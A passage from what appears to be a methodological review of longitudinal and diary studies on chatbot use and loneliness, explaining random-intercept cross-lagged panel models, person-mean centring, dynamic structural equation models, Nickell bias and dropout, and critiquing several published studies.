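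A third wave separates them. If the similarity is all stable, the first and third waves will also correlate 0.75. If it is all carry-over, they will correlate 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. A correlation of 0.625 would point to a mixture. As the gap goes from nothing to one wave to two, the correlation falls by 0.25 and then by 0.125, so departures must shrink by half at each step. With carry-over of 0.5, the stable share works out as

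(0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model (RI-CLPM) of use and loneliness has thirteen unknowns when there are two waves of data, but two waves provide only ten variances and covariances from which to estimate them. Three waves provide twenty-one, and the model then has at most twenty unknowns.

Cao proves that three waves are enough if the carry-over and lagged paths stay the same from wave to wave and departures eventually fade. If some departures are permanent, more waves do not help, because a permanent departure that began before the study looks just like a difference in usual level. Departures that fade very slowly can cause similar trouble in practice, and the software may fail to find a stable solution.

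Researchers can check whether a data set needs random intercepts. *To Vary or Not To Vary* (2025) describes a test based on the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model accounts for the data than another. In its example, the log Bayes factors for leaving out the two random intercepts were −738 and −267. Statisticians usually treat values below about −5 as very strong evidence against leaving an intercept out, so the simpler classic model was clearly inadequate for those data.

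### The dispute over the two models

Replication Index's *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False* (2020) notes that Rogosa had criticised the classic cross-lagged model forty years earlier, and attributes the model's continued use to psychologists' lack of training in analysing panel data.

In 2021 Ulrich Orth and colleagues defended the classic cross-lagged panel model, arguing that it and the RI-CLPM answer different questions. The RI-CLPM concerns what follows when someone is lonelier than usual, while the classic model concerns what happens to people who are lonelier than others. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports that defenders of the classic model think many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences, which the RI-CLPM removes before it estimates any lagged path.

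Richard Lucas replied in 2023 that the classic cross-lagged panel model is almost never the right choice. His simulations showed that, under realistic conditions, the model is very likely to produce cross-lagged effects that do not exist and sometimes underestimates those that do. Interpreting the result as a between-person effect does not solve the problem, because stable differences between people still confound it.

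Lucas has the better argument about harm. The classic path correctly predicts that D will become lonelier between spring and summer and that E will not, but persuading D to stop using the chatbot in spring would not have made D any less lonely.

The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model (RI-CLPM) can miss slow harm. If someone has gradually lost most of their friends over five years of heavy use and then joins a one-year study, both their use and their loneliness will be high at every wave. Because neither changes much during the study, the model will treat both as stable differences between people. The harm will appear only in the correlation between the random intercepts, where researchers can't distinguish it from selection or a shared cause.

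A random intercept also doesn't remove confounders that change over time, such as a failing relationship. If the relationship leads someone to talk to a chatbot more than usual in spring and leaves them lonelier than usual by summer, their data raise c₁ even if the chatbot did no harm. Dealing with such confounders takes other methods. *Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures* (Mulder, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) compares some of these with cross-lagged models.

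Fast effects are also hard to study with panel surveys. If a chatbot changes someone's mood within a day, a survey every four months will mostly record the effect as a correlation at the same wave, which does not show which variable came first. As an example of how accounting for same-wave associations can change the cross-lagged estimates, Cao cites Speyer and colleagues' reanalysis of data on bullying and internalising problems, such as anxiety and low mood.

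### The gap between waves

The length of the gap affects the result even when the model is correct. Suppose 80% of any departure in use or loneliness carries over to the next week, and each standard deviation of extra use adds 0.05 standard deviations to loneliness a week later. Researchers who surveyed the same people at different intervals would find these paths from use to loneliness:

| Gap between waves | Path |
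|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.05 |
| 4 weeks | 0.10 |
| 8 weeks | 0.08 |
| 16 weeks | 0.03 |
| 52 weeks | less than 0.001 |

The path from chatbot use to later loneliness grows at first as the gap between surveys lengthens, because someone who uses a chatbot more this week will probably use it more next week too, and the added loneliness accumulates. Over longer gaps, the path shrinks as use and loneliness return to their usual levels. A team that surveyed people monthly would therefore report an effect that a team surveying them yearly would not, even though both had studied the same process.

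Researchers usually choose the gap between survey waves to fit budgets, school terms and how often people will answer a questionnaire, and rarely because they know how quickly chatbots affect users. The gap therefore varies between panels, which makes their path estimates hard to compare.

### Folk and Dunn's four waves

Folk and Dunn describe the largest panel of chatbot users with more than two waves in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. Hedrih reports that 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia completed at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart. Their average age was 40. In each survey, they reported how often they had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes, such as asking for advice on life decisions, having regular conversations or seeking company. Between 26% and 30% had done so at all.

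Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

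Dunn explains the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Social connection, as the study measured it, is closer to a stable view people have of themselves, which a chatbot is unlikely to change in a few months. Feelings of isolation change more easily, so an effect would show there first.

This is plausible, but stable differences between people could produce the same pattern without any effect. In the invented example, making loneliness more stable shrank the classic model's false path from use to loneliness and enlarged the one from loneliness to use. If people's usual levels were less strongly correlated, all these paths would be smaller, and the path from use to the more stable measure would be the first to lose statistical significance. Researchers would then find a link in both directions for isolation but in only one for connection,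 as Folk and Dunn did.

This is a serious rival to Dunn's explanation only if the analysis did not first remove stable differences. The abstract describes "increased" use predicting "increased" loneliness, but researchers use that wording for both models. In the RI-CLPM it means more than is usual for that person, while in the classic model it means more than the person's last score would predict, which is also true of D in the summer. If the analysis did remove stable differences, the false paths in the table would not arise, and changing circumstances would be the main alternative explanation.

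Folk and Dunn did ask about some life changes, namely moving home, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. Breakups tended to be followed by lower social connection but not by more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link between the two. Hedrih does not list illness, debt or quarrels with friends among the events.

The results for the two measures may also differ less than they seem to. The two estimates could be close even though only the one for isolation is significant. Showing that chatbots affect isolation more than connection would require a test of the difference between the estimates.

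### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed their Character.AI users twice, on average 362 days apart. They could not fit an RI-CLPM with only two waves, so they used a single model to predict wellbeing at the second survey from wellbeing at the first and engagement with chatbots at both.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey were not clearly worse off a year later than others who started with the same wellbeing (standardised path −0.03, p = 0.51). People who were intensive users at the second survey did have lower wellbeing at that time, and early intensive users tended to remain intensive users. The indirect association between early intensive use and later wellbeing, through later intensive use, was also only −0.03.

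The paper presents this as a pathway from early engagement through sustained engagement to lower wellbeing. But people reported their sustained engagement and their wellbeing in the same questionnaire. Someone whose year had gone badly might have turned to the chatbot more as a result, which would produce the same data.

The evidence that chatbots displace time with other people has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues asked about this time only at the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. Intensive users may have spent less time with others all along. The indirect association was also small. More intensive chatbot use was associated with less time with others in person (−0.17, standardised), and more of that time was associated with higher wellbeing (about 0.14, standardised), which multiply to about −0.02.

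They also argue that different forms of engagement reinforce each other over time. People who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey later used them more for companionship (0.32) and told them more about themselves (0.28), even after adjustment for earlier companionship use and self-disclosure. People could be drawn in this way, but a lasting taste for talking to chatbots would produce the same results. The earlier measures of companionship use and self-disclosure capture that taste imperfectly, so intensity of use would still help predict both later on, even after the adjustment.

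Two waves can still show whether people who differ at the start have different outcomes later. Researchers can also check whether people whose use rose became lonelier. This comparison removes stable differences between people, but it does not show which change came first. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies use three or more waves, several phone prompts a day, or continuous usage logs. They also simulated changes in use that might have happened between the surveys, and their results held up in a range of plausible scenarios, though simulations cannot replace the missing measurements.

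### Panels in Japan and China

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. Its model estimated where people started on each variable and how much they changed, and related the changes to each other. In comparisons between people, using ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice was linked to greater loneliness, and through loneliness to lower wellbeing. This indirect link did not appear in the longitudinal analysis.

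The paper suggests that the effects may be short-lived. Another possibility is that there were none, and that lonely people just ask chatbots for advice more often. A third is that too few people changed their habits much in six months for an analysis of change to detect an effect. The study did find that using ChatGPT for programming was linked to falling wellbeing, and loneliness played no role in that link. But it compared seven types of use, and with seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30%.

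*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) is the clearest case of an attempt to fit an RI-CLPM to data on AI use. Hu surveyed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times, about eight weeks apart. The questions measured how supported students felt when using chatbots, not how much they used them, with statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for."

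The RI-CLPM did not converge (the software could not find stable estimates), so Hu used a version of the classic model. Students who felt more supported by AI at the second wave were less lonely at the third (−0.17), but the same path from the first wave to the second was small and not significant (−0.04). Feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about social situations at the next wave (0.16 both times), and anxious students tended to become lonelier. The link with lower loneliness appeared among students with plenty of support from family and friends, but was close to zero among those with little.

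Hu's first classic model fitted the data poorly, but the fit improved after Hu added direct paths from the first wave to the third for each variable. The need for these paths is a sign of stable differences between people. If each wave affected only the next, correlations should be weaker between waves that are further apart. For example, if loneliness at neighbouring waves correlated 0.5, the first and third waves should correlate about 0.25. With stable levels and no carry-over, they would still correlate 0.5. Hu therefore describes the results as predictions, not as effects within individuals.

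Hu's depression figures are also hard to reconcile, which raises doubts about the data. The average score was almost the same at the second and third waves (12.39 and 12.45, with similar spreads), but the share of students above the cut-off for moderate symptoms rose from 55% to 73%.

*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early panel, surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. It is now mainly of historical interest because AI then mostly meant voice assistants, social robots and early chatbots such as Xiaoice. The share of adolescents classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Those with more anxiety and depression were more likely to become dependent later, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Huang, Lai and colleagues concluded that excessive panic was unnecessary.

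That conclusion is strong for a study with two waves and a classic model. If anxiety and depression were more stable than dependence on AI, which was new to many of these adolescents, stable differences between adolescents would be enough to make the path from mental health to dependence larger than the reverse path. The model could also have missed a harmful effect of dependence on mental health. Few of the adolescents could have had the kind of long personal conversations that people now have with chatbots.

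### RI-CLPM results on internet use

Some panel studies of general internet use have separated the two levels. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied the RI-CLPM to four waves of data on 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 and over, collected between 2011 and 2022. When people used the internet socially more than usual, they tended to be slightly less lonely than usual at the next wave (−0.07). Loneliness did not predict later internet use. The waves were about three years apart, so any effect that faded within months would have disappeared by the next wave. Most of the contact was presumably with other people, so the findings are a poor guide to the effects of chatbots.

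Hou, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Beyond access*, studied older people in China who were already online. Those who did fewer kinds of things on the internet in 2020 had more depressive symptoms in 2023, even after adjustment for their symptoms in 2020. They also separated variation within people from variation between them, and found that the association was chiefly a stable difference between people. There was little sign that a person who broadened their activities would become less depressed, so the association alone is weak grounds for teaching older people to do more online.

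### People who drop out

Every panel loses participants, and the people who leave may differ from those who stay. Of the 2,149 people in Folk and Dunn's study, 979 completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three. The remaining 704, about a third, completed only one or two, so they provide little or no information about how their own use and loneliness changed together.

Dropout matters most when it depends on what happened to people after the last survey they answered. Suppose 1,000 heavy users join a panel, and 200 of them become much lonelier before the second wave. If 30% of those 200 answer again, compared with 60% of the other 800, the second wave will include 60 people who became lonelier and 480 who did not. The share who became lonelier will appear to be 11%, when it was 20%.

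Researchers usually check for this by comparing the first answers of people who stayed with those of people who left. In Huang and colleagues' study, the two groups differed slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, in anxiety, depression and dependence on AI. Hu found no significant differences. Such checks are worth doing, but they could miss the problem in the example above, because the 200 people might have looked like everyone else at the first wave.

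Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, mostly because people had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation of higher intensity of use at the first survey, so the heaviest users were the most likely to be missing. The odds were also 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing. The sample's average wellbeing would therefore have fallen even if nobody's wellbeing had changed.

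To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used the Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on that chance to the main regressions. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. They used the number of tasks each person had previously completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. But this number may be somewhat related to wellbeing, since people who do many paid surveys at home might also spend less time with others.

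Some people stop using a chatbot but stay in the study. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 no longer used Character.AI, and Zhang and colleagues counted their engagement as zero. Among the 331 who still used it, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). These percentages exclude everyone who had stopped. As a share of all 439 respondents, the 217 come to 49%.

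## Diary data: multilevel and dynamic models of day-to-day change

In a diary study, people answer a few short questions once or several times a day, usually for a week or more. This can produce dozens of scores per person, compared with perhaps three or four in a panel study. Researchers call such closely spaced measurements *intensive longitudinal data*. They can use them to compare a user's days of heavy use with the same user's days of light use, and to check whether the difference varies between users.

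### How researchers collect daily data

The simplest method is one questionnaire each evening. In *Psychology students' use of ChatGPT*, a study plan registered before data collection, students report each day whether they used ChatGPT or a similar tool, for how many hours, and whether for study or private purposes. They also rate how overloaded with information they feel. The plan predicts that heavier use will go with more overload on the same day and the next.

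Phone prompts come more often, and answering them depends less on memory. *Temporal dynamics of rumination in daily life* used a typical schedule of five prompts a day for 14 days, which gives up to 70 answers per person. The example data in *DSEM book chapter*, a website accompanying a handbook chapter on these methods, come from 129 people whose phones beeped ten times a day for six days.

Usage logs record when and for how long someone used an app, so they avoid the errors people make when estimating their own hours. But they don't measure loneliness, so researchers usually have to combine them with questionnaires.

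In some studies, participants answer questions after each conversation instead. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 university students talked to a voice chatbot in ten daily sessions of about five minutes each. After each session, they rated, among other things, how much they had enjoyed it and how well the chatbot seemed to remember them. This design can show how a relationship with a chatbot develops, but not what happens on days of heavier use, because every session was about the same length.

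### The multilevel model

The standard analysis gives each person's usual use and their daily departure from it separate places in one equation:

loneliness today = b₀ + b₁ × usual use + b₂ × (today's use − usual use) + u + e

Usual use is the person mean, and subtracting it from today's use is *person-mean centring*. The remaining terms have these meanings:

- b₁ is the between-person slope. If one person usually uses a chatbot for an hour a day more than another, their usual loneliness differs by b₁ on average.
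- b₂ is the within-person slope. On a day when someone uses the chatbot for an hour more than usual, their loneliness differs from its usual level by b₂ on average.
- u is the random intercept. It lets someone be lonelier, day in and day out, than other people with the same usual use.
- e is whatever else made today different.

*Ordinal state‐trait regression for intensive longitudinal data* gives the same equation for mental focus and happiness. It also points out that the equation treats ratings as continuous, although most questions about feelings offer only a few ordered answers.

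For the three invented users, with weeks in place of days, b₀ and b₁ are both 5/6 and b₂ is −0.5. User B averages 5 hours of chatbot use a week and used it for 6 hours in the third week. The equation predicts a usual loneliness score of 5/6 + 5/6 × 5 = 5 for B. Subtracting 0.5 for the extra hour gives 4.5, which is B's actual score that week.

In real data, the within-person and between-person slopes often differ. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* found that the length of phone sessions was associated with depressed mood only in comparisons between people, while the time between keystrokes was associated with it only within people. A monitoring tool based on session length would therefore help identify people who tend to have low mood, while one based on typing speed might detect when a particular person's mood had changed.

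The equation so far gives everyone the same b₂. Adding a *random slope* replaces it with b₂ + v, where v is the difference between a person's slope and the average. The model then estimates both the average slope and how much slopes vary. If slopes followed a bell curve with an average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 37% of users would be lonelier on days of heavier use, which readers could not tell from the average alone.

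Researchers can also test whether a personal characteristic predicts a person's slope. In the phone-prompt studies by Hui and colleagues, for example, cooking for others was associated with larger momentary gains for introverts. The plan for the ChatGPT diary predicts that the link between use and information overload will be weaker in students who are more open to experience or have used such tools for longer.

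### Entering raw use alone

A researcher might skip the centring and simply enter today's hours:

loneliness today = b₀ + b × today's use + u + e

The random intercept only partly accounts for stable differences between people. The slope b still blends the between-person and within-person slopes, as it does in a one-time survey, but with different weights.

Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, simulated 100 people with 20 measurements each. The true within-person slope was 0.3 and the true between-person slope was 1. Person-mean centring gave an estimate of 0.30. Raw scores gave 0.32 when people also differed a lot for reasons unrelated to the predictor. When those other differences were absent and the daily scores were noisy, the estimate rose to 0.49 because differences between people then had more influence on it.

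The plan for the ChatGPT diary correctly specifies person-mean centring for variables measured daily. But its example code, which runs on randomly generated data, uses raw hours. Anyone who reused that code on real diaries without first centring the hours would get an estimate that blends within-person and between-person effects.

Another way to separate the slopes is to keep raw use and add the person mean as a second predictor:

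loneliness today = b₀ + b₂ × today's use + c × usual use + u + e

The coefficient on today's use is again the within-person slope. The coefficient c is the *contextual effect*, which Hamaker and Grasman, following a textbook by Stephen Raudenbush and Anthony Bryk, define as the between-person slope minus the within-person slope. The name suits research on schools, where c measures how much a school's average matters for pupils who are themselves alike. In a diary study, c compares two people who used the chatbot equally today but differ in their average use.

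For the three invented users, c is 0.83 − (−0.5) = 1.33. If two people each used a chatbot for six hours this week, the model predicts that the one who usually uses it for six hours a week will be 1.33 points lonelier than the one who usually uses it for five. Despite its name, a contextual effect need not be causal.

c is easily mistaken for the between-person slope because each is the coefficient on the person mean in its own model. In the second set of invented data, the between-person slope was 0 and the within-person slope was 0.5, so c is −0.5. Someone who read c as the between-person slope would conclude that habitual heavy users are less lonely than light users, when the two groups do not differ.

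With a random slope, the centred and uncentred models no longer fit the data identically, but both still estimate the average within-person slope.

### From the same day to the next day

A positive within-person slope shows that loneliness and heavy use tend to fall on the same days, but not which came first. Someone may have talked to a chatbot all evening because the day had already been lonely. According to *Measuring Coping Strategies in Daily Life*, a review of diary and prompt studies, most such research has this limitation, even when researchers centred their data, because people reported what they did and how they felt over the same period. The review concludes that relatively little is known about how the effects of coping build up or fade.

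To study order, researchers relate today's loneliness to yesterday's use. They also need to account for yesterday's loneliness, because feelings persist. In 2018 Tihomir Asparouhov, Ellen Hamaker and Bengt Muthén brought these ideas together in the *dynamic structural equation model*, or DSEM. It combines three older methods: time-series models, which describe how one person changes from day to day, multilevel models, which handle many people at once, and structural equation models, which can include quantities that nobody observes directly. It works as follows:

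1. Split each score into a usual level and a departure from it. The model estimates the usual level along with everything else and does not simply average the scores. *Impact of a Momentary Mindfulness Intervention on Rumination* calls this latent centring.
2. Predict today's departure in loneliness from yesterday's departures:

   loneliness departure today = φ × loneliness departure yesterday + β × use departure yesterday + e

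3. Write a matching equation for use, in which yesterday's loneliness may lead to more or less use today.
4. Let φ, β and the size of the unexplained ups and downs differ from person to person, and let these differences correlate with each other and with people's usual levels.

Here φ is carry-over and β is the cross-lagged path from use to loneliness. The equations resemble those of the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, but in that model the paths are the same for everyone.

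Suppose φ is 0.5 and β is 0.2, and someone uses a chatbot for one hour more than usual on Monday, then returns to their usual hours. On Tuesday they are 0.2 points lonelier than they would have been. Half of that remains on Wednesday, which makes 0.1, then 0.05 on Thursday, and so on. Added up over all the following days, the extra hour comes to

0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

By the same arithmetic, someone who used the chatbot for an extra hour every day would eventually be 0.4 points lonelier than before, provided that the path is causal and stays the same.

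Extra use may persist too. If 30% of a departure in use carries over to the next day, Monday's extra hour brings another 0.3 hours on Tuesday and 0.09 on Wednesday, and the total effect on loneliness rises from 0.4 to 0.57. If loneliness also leads to more use, with a path of 0.1, the total rises only to 0.61. So a study can find that use predicts loneliness and loneliness predicts use without finding a spiral, because with paths of this size the effects soon fade.

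Carry-over matters as much as the cross-lagged path. With β at 0.2, an extra hour has a total effect of 0.25 points if a person's carry-over is 0.2, and 0.67 points if it is 0.7. In psychological research carry-over usually lies between 0 and 0.6, according to Hamaker and Grasman. They cite studies in which people with more depressive symptoms took longer to return to their usual mood. In their own example, 193 men and 192 women rated their feelings about their relationships every day, and bad feelings lasted longer in people who were less satisfied with the relationship. If loneliness also lasts longer in vulnerable users, a bad evening with a chatbot would harm them more overall, even if its immediate effect were the same for everyone.

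Sumida and colleagues show why it is useful to distinguish between the same day and the next. Students enjoyed a session more when the conversation felt natural and pleasant, but the quality of one conversation did not predict enjoyment of the next. But when students felt that the chatbot remembered them, they were more comfortable telling it about themselves in the following session. A company that tested only single sessions would learn which conversations people like, but could overlook a feature that leads users to confide more over time.

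### Too few days

Carry-over comes out too low in short diaries if researchers centre yesterday's score on a simple average, because one unusual day shifts the average, as in panels of three or four waves. Economists call the error *Nickell bias*, after Stephen Nickell, who derived a formula for it in 1981. With a true carry-over of 0.5, the formula gives these results for a large sample:

| Days in the diary | Average estimate of carry-over | Bias |
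|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.22 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| 14 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| 28 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 56 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

Doubling the number of days roughly halves the bias, as *Back to Feedback* (2025) also notes. In a two-week diary, a researcher who correctly estimated the cross-lagged path at 0.2 would calculate the total effect of an extra hour as 0.2 / (1 − 0.38) = 0.32, instead of the correct 0.4.

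Recruiting more people narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate of carry-over without reducing the bias, so the interval contains the true value less often. In Hamaker and Grasman's simulations with 20 measurements per person and a true average carry-over of 0.3, the estimate was about 0.07 too low regardless of the number of people. The 95% confidence interval contained the true value 76% of the time with 20 people, but only 20% of the time with 100.

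Knowing people's true usual levels would not solve the problem by itself. Hamaker and Grasman knew them, having generated the data, and found almost the same bias when they centred on the true values. The usual level appears twice in the equation, once as the level to which a person returns and once as the amount to subtract from yesterday's score:

loneliness today = usual level + φ × (loneliness yesterday − usual level) + e

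Ordinary multilevel software estimates each person's average loneliness but takes the average used for centring as given, and does not treat the two as the same quantity. *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (2025) explains that the bias disappears when the model uses its own estimate in both places, as DSEM does. For researchers who want only the average carry-over, Hamaker and Grasman suggest the simpler remedy of leaving yesterday's loneliness uncentred, which reduced the bias to less than 0.01 in their simulations. This advice applies only to the earlier value of the outcome, so researchers should still centre chatbot use.

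Short diaries can also bias the estimated path from use to loneliness. *Back to Feedback* shows that within-person estimates are biased whenever the outcome affects later values of the predictor. If people use a chatbot more after lonely days, their average use over the study reflects how lonely they were during it, so subtracting that average from each day's use carries their loneliness into the predictor.

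The study by Sumida and colleagues has both problems. Earlier enjoyment and self-disclosure predicted how well the chatbot seemed to remember the student later, but each student contributed at most nine transitions from one session to the next. They repeated the analysis with person-mean centred ratings, but their main model already removed each student's average, so this check could not reveal the bias. They considered 24 people too few for an RI-CLPM. Their results are more useful for choosing which ratings to follow up than for estimating how strong the links are.

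Careless or ambiguous answers also lower the estimated carry-over. Measurement error can seriously distort these estimates, according to *Modeling within-level latent interaction effects in multilevel vector-autoregressive models*. If a fifth of the day-to-day variance in loneliness scores is random error, a true carry-over of 0.5 will look like 0.4, even in a very long diary. Asking several questions about loneliness at each prompt lets the model separate the feeling from the error.

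### Trends during the study

Person-mean centring removes a person's average but leaves any steady rise or fall in the data. Suppose use and loneliness both climb steadily over a fortnight, perhaps because exams are approaching, and this climb accounts for half of each person's variance in both. Even if the rest of the variation is unrelated, use and loneliness will correlate 0.5 within people. A trend also makes neighbouring days more alike, which inflates estimates of carry-over from one day to the next.

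The usual remedy is to include time in the model, as Sumida and colleagues did by adding the session number to their equations. *The interdependence of substance use, satisfaction with life, and psychological distress*, which used data from 164 people measured 11 times, went further. It allowed trends to differ between people and calculated carry-over from what remained after removing those trends.

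Removing trends makes sense when they come from exams or the season, but it can also remove the harm researchers are looking for. If a new user talks to a chatbot a little more each day and becomes a little lonelier as a result, removing the trend in loneliness would remove that effect. A careful study would report results with and without the adjustment, and check whether people whose use rose fastest also became lonelier fastest.

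### Uneven gaps

Prompts sent at the same times every day are still unevenly spaced, because people sleep. *Stress and emotion in a locked campus* sent questionnaires at 10 a.m., 4 p.m. and 10 p.m., so the gaps were six, six and twelve hours. If half of a feeling carries over for six hours, a quarter carries over for twelve. A model that treats every gap as one step would estimate a carryover of about 0.42, which is too low for the six-hour gaps and too high for the twelve-hour gap.

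One solution is to put the answers on a regular time grid. A six-hour grid would have a fourth slot at 4 a.m. that was always empty, and DSEM software would treat it as missing data. The campus study handled its gaps with a similar grid. The website for *DSEM book chapter* likewise records each answer in hours since the first day began.

*Continuous-time models* do without steps. They assume that a departure fades at a constant rate at every moment, so that

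carry-over over a gap of h hours = e^(−a × h)

where a is the rate of fading and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If carry-over is 0.5 over six hours, a is 0.116 per hour. The same rate gives 0.89 over one hour, 0.25 over twelve and 0.06 over a whole day. A fuller version does the same for the paths between use and loneliness. Researchers can then compare a study that prompted people every two hours with one that prompted them every evening, which they can't do directly with ordinary lagged paths.

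These models suit usage logs, which record the minute each conversation began, better than diaries that ask for the day's total hours. They also assume that loneliness fades at the same rate overnight as during the day, which may not be true. Unless the rate is constant, researchers can infer little about the first ten minutes after a conversation from a rate estimated from gaps of six hours or more.

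### Missed prompts

People miss prompts when they are asleep, driving or bored with the study. This does little harm to the analysis if it is unrelated to how they feel, but it is a problem if they are less likely to answer at the times that matter most.

Suppose a diary study covers 200 evenings of heavy chatbot use and 200 of light use. People feel lonely on 100 (50%) of the heavy-use evenings and 50 (25%) of the light-use ones. They answer 32% of diary prompts on heavy-use evenings when they feel lonely, and 96% on all other evenings.

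| | Lonely evenings answered | Other evenings answered | Share lonely among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 32 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 25% |
| Light use | 48 of 50 | 144 of 150 | 25% |

The association has vanished, even though people answered 320 of the 400 prompts. That is 80%, the completion rate that *Mood dynamics in adolescents and young adults* cites as the recommended minimum. A good overall response rate therefore doesn't guarantee that an association will show up in the data.

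The plan for the ChatGPT diary study is to analyze only complete observations, which would not fix this problem. DSEM software handles missing answers better than that when the gaps depend on something the study recorded. For example, if people tend to skip prompts after a lonely day, the model can use the previous day's loneliness score to estimate the missing one. The estimate is unreliable when people skip a prompt because of how they feel at that moment.

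Usage logs would help here, because they continue when people stop answering. In the example, a log would show that people answered 96% of prompts on light evenings but only 64% on heavy ones. Researchers would then know not to trust the result, though they still wouldn't know how people had felt when they didn't answer. They could also ask the next morning about the evening before, but those answers would rely on memory.

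Researchers often exclude participants who complete too few questionnaires. *The role of loneliness and negative schemas in the moment-to-moment dynamics*, for example, left out anyone who had completed fewer than a third. These participants provide little information about daily change, but if they miss questionnaires because they are unwell, excluding them makes the sample healthier than the population.

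### How many people and how many days

No single sample size is adequate for every diary study, because adding people mainly improves the estimate of the average slope, while adding days improves the estimate of each person's own slope. Suppose use has a within-person standard deviation of one hour, the unexplained part of loneliness has a standard deviation of one point, and people's slopes of loneliness on use have a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that a team can collect 7,000 answers. With 14 answers from each of 500 people, the standard error of the average slope is about 0.015. With 70 answers from each of 100 people, it is 0.023, so the first design estimates the average more precisely. But the standard error of one person's own slope is 0.28 in the first design and 0.12 in the second. Finding out which users are harmed therefore requires many answers from each person.

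Published studies give a rough idea of how many measurements per person researchers consider enough. *The interdependence of substance use, satisfaction with life, and psychological distress* judged 11 too few to estimate a separate carry-over for each person, so it estimated a single one for the whole sample. *Mood dynamics in adolescents and young adults* warns of bias for people with fewer than 20 usable transitions. *The bidirectional effects of obsessive-compulsive symptoms and difficulties in emotion regulation* collected 28 measurements from each of 122 people and judged this adequate based on simulation research.

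The target sample for the ChatGPT diary study is 120 students, which the researchers calculated would give at least an 80% chance of detecting the effects they expected. They planned to simulate only 40 studies at each sample size, although more simulations would have required only extra computing time. An estimate of 80% from 40 simulations has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true chance could be below 70%.

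Adding more prompts per day does not replace a longer study. Two weeks of five prompts a day and ten weeks of daily diaries can each produce seventy answers, but the first schedule is better for effects that last a few hours and the second is better for effects that take several weeks.

### Harm that began before the diary

Even ten weeks may be too short for emotional dependence on a chatbot, which could take months or years to develop. Suppose a user, F, went from one hour a day to four a year ago. Each extra hour adds only 0.01 points to the next day's loneliness, but 99% of any increase carries over from one day to the next. The long-run effect is

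0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 point for each extra hour a day

So F's three extra hours will eventually add 3 points. After a year, F's loneliness has risen from 3 to about 5.9.

F now joins a two-week diary study. F's loneliness rises by only about 0.01 points over those two weeks, because the harm is nearly complete. F's person means are about 4 hours of chatbot use and 5.9 points of loneliness, and the model subtracts both before estimating any day-to-day link. If F talks to the chatbot for five hours one evening, the next day's loneliness rises by 0.01 points, which could not be distinguished from zero even in the study of 500 people, where the standard error was 0.015.

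In the earlier example, with a carry-over of 0.5 and a path of 0.2, an extra hour a day had a long-run effect of 0.4 points. F's long-run harm per hour is two and a half times as large, but its next-day effect is a twentieth as large. A diary would therefore miss F's harm, though it would readily detect the smaller one in the earlier example.

As in a panel survey, the slow harm becomes part of people's usual levels, where researchers can't tell it from selection. If many users have a history like F's, researchers will find a positive between-person slope, a within-person slope near zero and therefore a large contextual effect. A null within-person result therefore does not rule out dependence.

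Dependence could make the within-person slope look beneficial. A smoker often feels calmer after a cigarette partly because it ends a craving that smoking created. Similarly, if a dependent user feels lonely and restless on days without the chatbot, they will feel better on days of heavier use, and the slope of loneliness on use will be negative. The same slope would appear if the chatbot were a harmless comfort. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours every evening also has no lighter days to compare, so people with the steadiest habits contribute least to the estimate of the slope.

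Researchers can recover some of this information by repeating the diary. In the example data for *DSEM book chapter*, people answered prompts for six days, received mindfulness training or no training, and later answered prompts for another six days. Researchers can use the model to test whether people's usual levels or their carry-over changed between the two periods. Chatbot researchers could run two-week diaries every six months to detect a rise in usual loneliness within a person. Old usage logs could show how someone's use had grown before the first diary, but not how lonely they had been at the time. To measure that earlier loneliness, researchers would have to start the first diary before people took up the chatbot.

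## Diary findings: how much effects differ from person to person

Few diary studies have compared chatbot users' days of heavier and lighter use, and most of those measured something other than wellbeing. The more developed research on phones and social media has found small average associations within people, but researchers disagree about whether those averages hide a minority who are worse off.

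### Diaries of chatbot users

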